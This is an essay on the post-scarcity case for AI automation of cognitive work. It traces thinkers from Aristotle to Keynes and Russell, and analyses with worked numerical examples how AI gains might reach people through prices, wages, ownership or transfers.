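# Post-Scarcity Arguments for Automating Cognitive Work, and the Question of Who Benefits

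## The argument that AI abundance will set people free

According to the post-scarcity argument for automation, artificial intelligence (AI) will take over cognitive work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of thinking, such as that of accountants, lawyers, managers and researchers. Goods and services will then be so plentiful that people can meet their material needs without working for pay, a condition called post-scarcity. People who make the argument usually add that those who no longer need a job will turn to art, science or philosophy. Pure mathematics is a good example of such a pursuit. Mathematicians do it for its own interest, without regard to its uses, and it requires little equipment but a great deal of time.

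### The premises

No single author owns the argument, so any statement of it is a reconstruction. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI comes to do most or all cognitive work.
2. As a result, output becomes abundant.
3. The abundance reaches everyone.
4. People therefore no longer need to work for pay.
5. With their time their own, they take up pursuits they value for themselves, such as pure mathematics.
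6. So automating cognitive work is good for people in general.

Speakers usually leave out the third premise and go straight from the second to the fourth. The gap is easy to miss because under the first premise people no longer have jobs and so have free time. But a laid-off bookkeeper with no savings and the heir to a shipping fortune both have free time, and only the heir can live without a wage. The first two premises imply that there is a great deal of output and that the bookkeeper did not help produce it. They don't imply that she will get any of it, and the fourth premise is false for her until someone settles how she will.

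Employers pay wages to get work done, but wages also give workers a claim on part of what the economy produces. If machines do the work, wages are no longer needed to get it done, and nobody need regret that. But people will still need some claim on what the economy produces, and the technology doesn't provide one.

The first premise looks less speculative than it did a few years ago, even for work as hard as mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI models gained the ability to do mathematical research this year. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, counts proofs of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, among recent AI results. The argument now depends more on the third premise. The older writers who hoped for a life of leisure each had some answer about who would pay for it,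 and their answers differ a good deal.

### Whose labour paid for the leisure

In *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work. If the weaver's shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants, and masters would not need slaves. Aristotle uses the example to explain why a household needs slaves, though it reads like a forecast of automation. Because tools do not move by themselves, the owner needs one that does, and Aristotle classes the slave as "a living possession". In the hypothetical case, the master gains because he no longer needs the slave, but Aristotle does not discuss what the former slave would live on.

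Aristotle writes that owners rich enough to avoid toil have stewards to run their households while they occupy themselves with philosophy or politics. The stewards gave orders to slaves, whose labour gave the owners time for philosophy. In the *Metaphysics* he says that mathematics began in Egypt because the priestly class there had leisure. Historians have since found that Egyptian geometry was a practical art of measurement, and that geometry as a deductive science began with the Greeks. But the priests' leisure still depended on other people growing their food.

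More than two thousand years later, the future American president John Adams included mathematics in a plan for his descendants. Writing to Abigail Adams from Paris, where he was a diplomat, he said in May 1780 that he must study politics and war so that "my sons may have liberty to study Mathematicks and Philosophy". His sons would also study navigation, commerce and agriculture, so that their own children could study painting, music and porcelain. Placing mathematics in the middle generation fits what he had just told Abigail, that a young country needed the useful arts more than the fine ones. The plan relies on each generation's work, rather than on machines, to free the next. Because parents pass this freedom to their own children, the plan doesn't explain how abundance would reach anyone outside the family.

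Wilde (1891), in *The Soul of Man*, an essay in favour of socialism, was the first of these writers to discuss the machine together with its owner. In his example, one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred lose their jobs, go hungry and start stealing, while the owner keeps everything the machine produces and has five hundred times what he should have. Wilde blamed private ownership for this. "Were that machine the property of all, everybody would benefit by it," he wrote. He wanted the state, which he conceived as a voluntary association, to make and distribute necessities while individuals made beautiful things. He agreed with the Greeks that culture requires slaves, but thought the slaves should be machines.

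Wilde therefore supplies the third premise explicitly, by changing who owns the machines. But he wanted machines to take over "unintellectual labour", such as mining coal, cleaning streets and running messages on wet days. He left the thinking to people, whereas the present argument would automate that too. He looked forward to scientists having the leisure to invent marvellous things for their own joy and everyone else's.

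The most famous forecast of abundance is by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) predicts that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in 2030 than in 1930, which requires steady growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes expected trouble on the way and helped popularize the term "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". Most people remember the essay for its fifteen-hour week, which Keynes proposed because he thought people would still need some work to be contented. Society should therefore share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

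How did Keynes think the gains would spread? He asks the reader to suppose that "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off", and the words "on the average" do the work of the third premise. An average can rise eightfold while most people stand still. He did expect economic necessity to lift from ever larger groups of people, and he had some grounds for it, since by his own estimate average living standards in Europe and the United States had already risen about fourfold in spite of an enormous growth in population. But he also named the four things that would govern the pace of progress: control of population, the avoidance of war, trust in science, and the rate of saving. The division of income is not on the list. (Nor did he claim that abundance would satisfy every want; he allowed that the wish to be above one's neighbours may be insatiable.)

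Two years later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made the division of the gains his main subject. *In Praise of Idleness* (Russell, 1932) describes an imaginary trade that makes all the pins the world needs in an eight-hour day. An invention then doubles what each man can make, but pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly sell any more of them. If the trade employs a hundred men, the work needed falls from 800 hours a day to 400. Russell says that in a sensible world all hundred would work four hours, but in the actual world fifty keep working eight hours and fifty lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same either way, but instead of everyone enjoying it, half the men are overworked and half are destitute.

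Russell acknowledges that Athenian slave-owners made a permanent contribution to civilisation that would have been impossible under a just economic system, and that the small leisure class of later times discovered the sciences and wrote the books even though it had no just claim to its advantages. He is optimistic because modern production can give everyone the leisure that only a few once had, so civilisation no longer has to depend on injustice. At the end of the essay, he promises that once nobody has to work more than four hours a day, everyone with scientific curiosity will be able to indulge it. None of the other writers comes closer to the modern form of the fifth premise.

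Those four hours of work produce the pins and also entitle the worker to "the necessities and elementary comforts of life". Russell shortens the working day but keeps the wage. If AI cuts the four hours to zero, his scheme no longer provides a basis for anyone to be entitled to those necessities and comforts.

### Musk and Khosla

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of the argument today. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he told reporters that by far the most likely outcome of advanced AI was an "age of abundance". He said people would have a "universal HIGH income", which would be more than a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone). He gave medicine as an example, saying that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better care than anyone in that room, himself included. Kanchwala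 (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, reports the remarks and adds that Musk had also used the phrase "universal high income" in 2023, without explaining how it differs from a basic income.

Musk asserted the third premise by calling the income "universal", without giving a reason for it. Someone has to pay that income, and he did not say who. He also said on the same occasion that jobs would change rather than vanish, as they did for the human "computers" who once worked out bank interest by hand. This seems at first to conflict with his other claims, since people who keep finding jobs can live on wages and don't need a new kind of income. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*, reconciles the two by suggesting that demand for human labour stays strong during the transition and that abundance is the long-run outcome. Hilotin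 also observes that nobody has yet demonstrated the means of distribution at the scale Musk has in mind.

Musk came closer to giving a reason in a July interview with *The Economist*. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he predicted money would not matter by 2036. He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, so money will have no purpose once machines make more of both than humans can consume. But producing enough for everyone does not ensure that each person gets a share, because the owners can withhold what they have. Musk's defender can answer that an owner with more than anyone could want loses nothing by sharing it, and that competition between owners would soon drive the price to nothing anyway. This answer is fair for goods that cost almost nothing to make, but much weaker for anything that uses up land, energy or computing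 capacity for which the owner has another use.

People also disagree about how much abundance to expect. Kanchwala contrasts Musk's forecast with an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. If Acemoglu is right, there would be little extra wealth to distribute in the next decade. His estimate does not settle what would happen to people if AI eventually did nearly all the work.

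Replying to Musk's July prediction, the investor Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and founder of Khosla Ventures, wrote that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads this as separating the problem of creating abundance through technology from the problem of finding the political will to distribute it.

Khosla had set out the longer version two years before, in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), published by Khosla Ventures. He estimates that within 25 years AI could do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, or about 64 percent of all work if jobs count equally. Most expertise, from oncology to structural engineering, would become nearly free. If growth in national output rose from 2 to 5 percent a year, he argues, a country could afford to support people through the change. (Over 25 years, 2 percent growth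 multiplies output by about 1.6 and 5 percent by about 3.4.) He also states the third premise explicitly, saying there would be enough to give citizens, "via some redistribution effort", a minimum standard of living well above today's.

Khosla's reason for expecting the gains to be shared is political. He says Western capitalism exists by permission of democracy and its voters, and voters who stand to lose from automation can demand a share. This is a serious argument, but it applies only to people whose votes count and who live in the country that collects the taxes. Khosla seems aware that the matter is open. After listing what people might do once they are free of survival jobs, including the sciences, philosophy and the arts, he adds that "the real question is whether or not everyone will be able to participate."

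### Shares of income, and four ways to get one

Capital means productive assets other than human labour, such as machines, software and buildings, and the ownership claims on them. It includes compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on. National income divides into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the work people do.

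Suppose a town has a hundred people. Ten of them own all the capital and do no paid work, and the other ninety work for them. The town produces goods worth $1,000,000 a year and pays $600,000 of that in wages, so the labour share is 60 percent. Then AI triples output. The table gives yearly incomes at unchanged prices, for three guesses about the new labour share.

| | Output | Labour share | Income per worker | Income per owner |
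|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | 60% | $6,667 | $40,000 |
| AI, labour share halves | $3,000,000 | 30% | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| AI, labour share falls to a sixth | $3,000,000 | 10% | $3,333 | $270,000 |
| AGI, owners hire nobody | $3,000,000 | 0% | $0 | $300,000 |

Average income triples in all three cases, from $10,000 to $30,000 a head. Workers' total income is the labour share multiplied by output, so when output triples, their income rises as long as their share stays above a third of its original level, which here is 20 percent. A falling labour share therefore does not by itself make workers poorer. In the second row, their share halves but their income rises by 50 percent. The last row rests on an assumption, because people might still be paid to do some jobs even if AI can do all of them.

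The same figures support the optimists' best argument, which is that sharing takes a smaller fraction of output as output grows. Giving each of the ninety their old $6,667 costs $600,000. That was 60 percent of everything the town produced before AI, and it is 20 percent after output triples. If output grew tenfold, it would be 6 percent, and the ten owners would still be far richer than ever before. In the last row, however, the ninety have nothing left to bargain with except their votes, if they can vote.

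There are four routes by which output could reach one of them:

- Prices. AI makes goods cheaper, so the same money buys more. Khosla's essay leans heavily on this with its nearly free doctors and tutors. Nobody has to pass a law for it to work, but a lower price stretches the money a person already has, and someone with no money gains only from what is free.
- Wages. People go on selling some kind of work, perhaps for fewer hours and better pay, as Russell wanted.
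- Ownership. People hold part of the capital and live on what it earns, which is Wilde's answer. If the ninety owned a fifth of the town's capital, they would have their $600,000 in the last row without doing any work.
- Transfers. The state taxes the owners and pays the money out, as cash or as public services. A tax of a fifth on the owners' income would raise the same $600,000. Several leaders of AI companies have made proposals of this kind.

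A society could combine lower prices, wages, capital ownership and public transfers, and a person with a small public payment may live well if prices fall far enough. But each route depends on different people. Prices fall if sellers have to compete, and wages last as long as employers want something that only people can supply. Ownership benefits those who acquired or received capital before its value rose, and transfers depend on a government that can tax the owners and keeps choosing to do so.

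## What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

If prices fell until everything was free, nobody would need wages, shareholdings or public payments. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines a world in which nature gives everyone whatever they could wish for, without work or worry. Nobody there farms or goes to sea. "Music, poetry, and contemplation form his sole business," Hume writes of a person in this world. Proponents of the post-scarcity argument promise much the same life.

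Hume thinks nobody would have invented property in a world of abundance. If a neighbour took a man's loaf, the man could take another just as good, so he would suffer no harm and a rule against taking loaves would be pointless. In the real world, Hume notes, people leave air and water in common, though in a dry country with few inhabitants they might own water but not land. Abundance in his sense therefore depends on the good and the place, and an economy can have it for some goods and lack it for others.

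Two centuries later the American philosopher John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He listed moderate scarcity among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people have a use for principles of fair division. People would not need such principles if resources were so plentiful that nobody had to cooperate, and they could not keep to them if resources were so short that cooperation broke down.

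### How much is enough

A good is beyond scarcity only if the supply covers everything people would take if it were free. If there are *n* people, person *i* would take *dᵢ* at a price of zero, and the supply is *S*, the condition is *d₁* + *d₂* + … + *dₙ* ≤ *S*.

A good is no longer scarce if there is enough to give everyone as much as they would want at a price of zero. Air passes this test almost everywhere, though not in a submarine. A low price is not enough to pass, because people may want far more of a one-cent good when it is free than anyone can supply. A price of zero is not enough either. A free clinic with a six-month waiting list and a free chatbot with a daily limit both fail, because their suppliers ration them in other ways. Even a good that passes can be out of reach for someone without money. A digital textbook passes because another copy costs almost nothing, but a publisher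 who holds the copyright can still charge $80 for it.

Musk's prediction that money will lose its purpose implies that every good will pass this test. Karl Marx had a similar hope. In 1875 he put distribution according to need in a later phase of communism, when wealth would flow much more abundantly. The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Marx had relied on abundance to avoid the question of fair shares. Marx feared that anything less than overflowing plenty would bring back the struggle over necessities, so he had to predict it. Cohen thought the limits of the planet ruled it out. People who care about equality therefore have to say what a fair division would be while there is too little to satisfy every want.

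A defender of post-scarcity can reply that the argument only requires meeting everyone's needs, which have limits that wants may lack. A person can eat only so many meals and sleep in only one bed. Meeting needs requires far less than producing everything people would take for free, and a rich economy can do it. Even in the eighteenth century, Hume conceded that if people divided nature's gifts equally and worked to improve them, everyone would have all the necessities of life and most of the comforts. He still opposed equal division, partly because policing it would require a tyranny and partly because it would discourage work. The second objection is somewhat weaker if machines do the work, although somebody still has to build and finance them.

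This reply makes abundance easier to reach, but it also makes distribution matter again. Under Hume's boundless plenty, everyone can take what they want, but when there is merely enough, each person's portion still has to get to them. The world already grows more than enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry. So a defender who uses the weaker condition to show that abundance is achievable can't then use the stronger one to show that it will reach everybody.

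### From a lower cost to a fuller basket

Most goods, then, will still have a price, but competition can push it close to what they cost to produce. Suppose a tax preparation firm spends $400 in staff time on each return, and AI cuts that to $40. If many firms have the same tool, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $40. A client who used to pay $400 then has about $360 to spend on something else. The client's real income, meaning what their income can buy, has gone up even though their pay hasn't.

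Clients of a monopolist do worse. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and nobody will pay more than $600. The most profitable price is then halfway between the firm's cost and $600. The monopolist charges $500 when a return costs $400 to prepare, and $320 when it costs $40. The cost has dropped by $360 and the price by $180, so the firm keeps half the saving on every return. In practice, the AI developer charges the tax firm and the tax firm charges the client, so either can keep part of the saving if it has few rivals.

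Buyers may notice the change first in software. Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, compares AI coding tools to the replicator in *Star Trek*, a machine that produces food or spare parts on request. He asks why a business should pay a monthly fee for an accounting program if a coding tool can make a decent imitation for free. But he adds that the business still needs the coding tool, whose developer depends on the large cloud companies for computing.

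How much a family gains depends on how much of its spending goes to things AI makes cheaper. Suppose a family spends $100 on a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes a fifth of that basket 90 percent cheaper. The $20 part now costs $2, so the whole basket costs $82, and $100 buys 100/82 as much as before, or about 22 percent more. If that fifth becomes free, the basket costs $80 and $100 buys 25 percent more. If AI cuts the price of a share *s* of the basket by a fraction *c*, the family can buy 1/(1 − *sc*) times as much.

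| Part of the basket AI affects | Gain if that part is 90% cheaper | Gain if that part is free |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 22% | 25% |
| Half | 82% | 100% |
| Four fifths | 257% | 400% |

As long as AI affects only a fifth of the basket, making that fifth free is only slightly better than making it very cheap. Extending AI to the rest of the basket matters much more. The figures slightly understate the gain, because a real family would buy more of whatever had become cheap. In the first case, an 18 percent fall in a family's income would cancel the benefit. The 22 percent gain in purchasing power does not help the laid-off bookkeeper, who has no income.

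### How much of the gain innovators keep

The most encouraging evidence on pass-through for optimists is a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He reasoned that if innovators kept much of the value of their inventions, profits would rise well above the normal return on capital when productivity grew fast. He modeled this relationship using data from the American nonfarm economy from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy them. By his estimate, they keep about 2.2 percent of the total gain over the life of an innovation.

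The innovator's share of the savings shrinks each year. If an invention saves the public $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and about $31 of the $1,000 saved over ten years. After twenty years, the innovator has kept about $35 of the $2,000 saved.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent counts the extra profit from innovating but leaves out the ordinary return on capital, so it does not measure everything that owners of capital gain from progress. If a company builds a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and earns a normal return on them, that income belongs to its owners but does not count toward the 2.2 percent. The share of national income going to capital could rise a great deal without contradicting his result. The people who enjoyed those lower prices also mostly had jobs, at wages that rose over the period.

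Researchers have begun to measure what users gain from AI. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they do pay, and it can be large for a free chatbot. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each American user in their study one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all generative AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that users would need an average of $124.50 a month in March 2026. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The latest figure, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from growth in the number of users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

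Users' valuations varied widely around the average. Half of users in March would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so the true average could be higher. It could also be lower, because people in an online survey don't have to act on their answers and may overstate how much they would turn down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers get most of the gains, and they cite Nordhaus's result as a precedent. They compare the surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, a figure based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner. That comparison leaves out sales to businesses, which have become very large. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, cites press reports that put the revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,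 at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. When the buyer is a business, households gain only if that business faces enough competition to make it pass on its savings.

Consumer surplus also isn't income. A bookkeeper who would have to be paid $124.50 to give up a chatbot for a month benefits from having it, but she can't pay her rent with that benefit.

### Will AI suppliers have to pass it on?

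Nordhaus's low figure depends on rivals catching up quickly, as AI developers have been doing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. During 2025 the number of organisations offering models rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. The paper finds that the best performance available in 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a smaller price drop, about sixtyfold in 45 months, for the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Even at that rate, the price halved about every eight months.

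Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured market concentration by summing the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The sum fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal sellers to five.

Open-weight models cause much of the downward pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained model, so any company with suitable computers can run it and sell access. A developer that keeps its model closed can charge more only if its model is better or more convenient than the best open alternative. Any lead in quality tends to be short. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

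Buyers often choose more expensive models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet handled less than 30 percent of tokens, the small units of text that suppliers bill for. The price of any given level of ability fell sharply, but customers kept switching to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly flat.

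Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that by August 2026 open-weight models were handling 56 percent of tokens on a service run by the cloud company Vercel. That figure measures use, and spending could be divided very differently. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, they would account for only about 11 percent of the spending.

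Closed developers have since cut their own prices. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the software company Village, identifies the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets per task. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41 percent of those budgets in June, but at only 3 percent by the end of October. (With a wider range of budgets, the October figure is 16 percent.) Two cheap releases from OpenAI caused most of the change. This is good for buyers for now, since the closed developers won by offering more for less. Village also calculates that a task that cost 79 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its release costs about 2 cents with a newer model.

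Open models are less reassuring over a longer period, because they hold prices down only as long as somebody pays to train them and gives them away. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of several of the strongest open models, started a price war in May 2026 by announcing a permanent 75 percent discount. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that by the end of June it was adding a surcharge at busy hours. In August it raised its peak price per million tokens from $0.28 to $1.32, with half-price service at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, counts this as the first rise in an open model's list price. But other companies can also run DeepSeek's published models and undercut it if its price is well above the cost of running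 them, so if the increase lasts, a shortage of computing capacity is the likelier explanation.

Du found that prices of the cheapest class of model halve about every 1.1 years, whereas prices of flagship models show hardly any trend. Models that work through a problem at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. The newsletter Interconnects describes AI coding agents as the first large market in which customers will keep paying much more for better models, and predicts that the leading developers will become slower to make their best models generally available. In the pricing model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, people with little to gain from AI choose the cheap open alternative and those with much to gain stay with the premium closed product, so its developer cuts prices mainly for the customers in between.

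Company accounts don't yet show how much the leading developers will keep. Williams notes that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion from the same filing.

On this evidence, Nordhaus's pattern will probably repeat for the AI that an ordinary household needs. A good tutor or a correct tax return doesn't require the newest model, and a model a few months old soon becomes very cheap. The four-month lead is the main reason this prediction might fail. The lead is worth little if a developer can only use it to sell slightly better answers, but it would be worth far more if the developer could use its best model to take over other industries, or to build the next model before anyone else caught up.

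### The gain moves to whatever is still scarce

Even if competition pushes the price of AI close to zero, households may not get the whole benefit, because AI needs other inputs and their owners can charge for them. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) shows this with a small model. A solved problem is worth 1, and AI working alone solves a fraction *z* of the problems it gets, so each problem has an expected value of *z*. That value is split between the owner of the compute, who gets a rent *r*, and whoever controls the problem, who gets a price *p*, so *p* + *r* = *z*. Someone might control a problem by having the patient's records, the customer's account or the legal right to do the job.

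Creating new tasks for AI also has a cost, *C*, because someone has to turn a vague need into a definite task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80 percent of them. If *C* is 0.3, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until all the compute is busy. The price of a task settles at 0.3, and the owners of compute earn the other 0.5. If *C* is 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, because each would cost more than it brought in. Some compute then sits idle and its rent falls to zero, while the people who control the existing tasks collect the entire 0.8. Garicano adds a case in which every task still needs a person, as in radiology, where liability and the variety of real patients keep a doctor involved. If compute is plentiful there, all the income goes to the workers. Who gains from cheap AI therefore depends on whether compute, tasks or workers are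 scarce.

Some of these requirements are physical. Land is the clearest case, because its supply hardly grows. If $30 of the family's $100 basket was rent, the same rent takes up 37 percent of their spending instead of 30 once the basket costs $82. The family and their neighbours now each have $18 to spare. If they all use it to bid for the same houses, rents can rise to $48, and the landlords end up with all the money AI had saved their tenants.

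That is the extreme case, and builders can soften it by putting up more homes. People who pay a great deal to live near jobs can also move to where land is cheap if they no longer need those jobs. The bookkeeper might live well in a village she could never have commuted from, provided she has money to live on.

Companies can build more power stations and data centres, so energy and compute are not fixed in the way land is. But AI uses both, and the more valuable its work becomes, the more its operators will pay for them. A data centre can run a tutor for a child or a trading program for an investment fund, and its owner will normally choose the customer who pays more. DeepSeek's surcharge at busy hours is a small example of users competing for the same machines. (A shortage of compute could also help support wages, by leaving employers a reason to hire people.)

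Care can also become more expensive because other work becomes more productive. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did when the composer wrote it. Yet musicians earn far more than they did then. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease. Suppose everybody earns $20 an hour, and an hour of work makes one chair or provides one hour of nursing. A chair and an hour of nursing then cost $20 each. Now suppose machines let a worker make ten chairs an hour, chairs still sell for $20, and chair-makers' pay rises to $200 an hour. Nurses will leave for the chair factory unless they earn about the same, so an hour of nursing rises to $200 too. A household that buys equal numbers of chairs and hours of care used to spend half its budget on care and now spends ten elevenths.

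The cost disease hardly harms people who work, because an hour's pay still buys an hour of nursing and now buys ten chairs instead of one. It harms people whose incomes have stayed the same, such as pensioners on fixed payments, who can now afford only a tenth as much care.

AI might not make care more expensive in the way Baumol described, because his mechanism depends on wages rising in the rest of the economy. If AI replaces office workers without creating well-paid jobs elsewhere, many of them will look for work in care, and competition among them could keep care affordable by keeping carers' pay low. AI can also make only some parts of care cheap. A diagnosis may cost almost nothing, while lifting a patient out of bed still takes a nurse, at least until robots can do it well.

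### Wanting more than other people have

Some scarcity would remain even if machines could make every physical object for nothing. Keynes touched on this in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", where he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which matter to people only because satisfying them puts them above others. Food is an absolute need, while wanting the largest house in the street is a relative one. Keynes accepted that relative needs might be limitless, but he based his forecast on the absolute ones. He thought people would soon satisfy those well enough to prefer spending their energy on other things.

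The economist Fred Hirsch thought that relative needs deserved more attention. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he wrote about positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them. He used the example of a crowd watching a parade, where one person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Hirsch argued that as societies get richer, people spend more of their income competing for positional goods. A university degree that once made a candidate stand out becomes the minimum for the same job, so students pay for a further degree to regain that advantage.

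A positional good can never pass the zero-price test. Many people would take the best view in the city if it were free, but only one household can have it. The same is true of first place in a competition and credit for proving a theorem first. More output cannot make these goods abundant, because their scarcity is part of what makes them valuable.

AI services can become positional too. Two companies in a lawsuit each want the better legal AI, so if one doubles its spending on compute, the other has reason to follow. Both may then pay more without improving their chances of winning. Contests like this are one reason to expect continuing demand for the most expensive models, however cheap the ordinary ones become.

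None of this refutes the weaker claim that AI could meet everyone's needs. A person who never gets the best view can still have enough to eat and plenty of free time, and people who care less about rank can stay out of many of these contests. Staying out is harder when the same purchase meets a basic need and also affects rank. A house provides shelter, but its address also carries status and often secures a place at a particular school. In a crowded city, families who are outbid on the best streets bid on the next best, which raises rents there even for people who only want somewhere to live.

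## What happens to wages when cognitive tasks are automated

Most people get their spending money from a job, so cheaper goods will help them only if their pay doesn't fall too much. In economists' standard models, average pay often rises in the long run when machines can do a job for less, although common sense suggests it would fall. Understanding why the models give this result also shows when it fails.

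### An economy made of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a large collection of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments, reconciles accounts and explains the figures to her employer. For each task, the employer compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine. Each cost is the worker's hourly wage or the machine's hourly price, divided by how much of the task gets done in an hour. The employer uses whichever is cheaper, and AI changes the comparison by making machines much better at some tasks.

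*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to estimate how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published the paper. The paper distinguishes automation, where AI does a task instead of a worker, from augmentation, where AI makes the worker more productive at it. It also allows for uneven use, since one law firm may have AI review its contracts while lawyers at another still read every page.

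When AI automates a task, workers lose all the wages they earned from it, however little the firm saves. Suppose a firm pays workers $100 a week to reconcile accounts, and AI can do it for $95. The firm switches and saves $5, but its workers lose $100, and $95 now goes to the owners of the AI system and its computers. If AI could do the job for $10, workers would lose the same $100, but the firm would save $90. Competition would turn much of that saving into lower prices, and customers could spend the difference on other things, many of which need workers. Automation that saves little therefore displaces as much work as automation that saves a lot, but people get much less in return through lower prices and new demand for labor.

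Where customers and firms spend the savings depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks. If the price of one task then halves relative to the others, firms use about 41 percent more of it, and their spending on it falls by about 29 percent. When the elasticity is below one, the tasks are complements, and spending shifts toward those that have become relatively expensive. For example, a builder who gets architectural plans for almost nothing still needs only one set per house, but may well want more carpenters. When it is above one, the tasks are substitutes, and spending shifts toward the cheaper ones instead. The choice of 0.5 is a judgement, because published estimates fall on both sides of one.

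### How workers and owners divide the saving

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

Δ ln *w* = Δ ln(*Y*/*L*) + Δ ln *s*

Here *w* is the wage, *Y*/*L* is output per worker, *s* is the labour share, and Δ ln means the change in natural logarithm, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. In one case in the town of a hundred people, output tripled and the labour share halved. The logarithms of 3 and ½ are 1.10 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5, matching the 50% rise in pay. The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict how AI will change either term.

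A second equation goes further. If firms compete, everything they take in ends up as payments to workers or to the owners of capital. When AI lets the same workers and machines produce more, the price of an hour's work, the price of using a machine, or both must therefore rise. Korinek and colleagues write this as

*s* Δ ln *w* + (1 − *s*) Δ ln *r* ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

where *r* is the rental price of capital. On the right-hand side, *m* is the share of workers' tasks that AI affects (weighted by the wages they account for), *d* is how often people use AI on those tasks, and *a* is the saving each time, in logarithms.

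In the worked example, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and is used for 40 percent of the instances of each, so it handles 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all instances. Each time it is used, it cuts the cost by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. Multiplying the 12 percent share by the 0.45 saving gives 0.054, and multiplying that by the labour share of 0.6 gives a productivity gain of about 0.032.

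If the price of capital doesn't change, the whole gain goes to wages, which rise by 0.054 log points, or about 5.5 percent. In the paper's baseline, the price of capital rises by 4.6 percent, which takes up 0.4 × 0.045, or 0.018, of the gain. The equation then gives a wage increase of about 2.4 percent, but it is an approximation that overstates the gain somewhat, and the exact figure is 1.9 percent. With the same technology, wages rise about three times as much when capital is plentiful enough that its price stays fixed.

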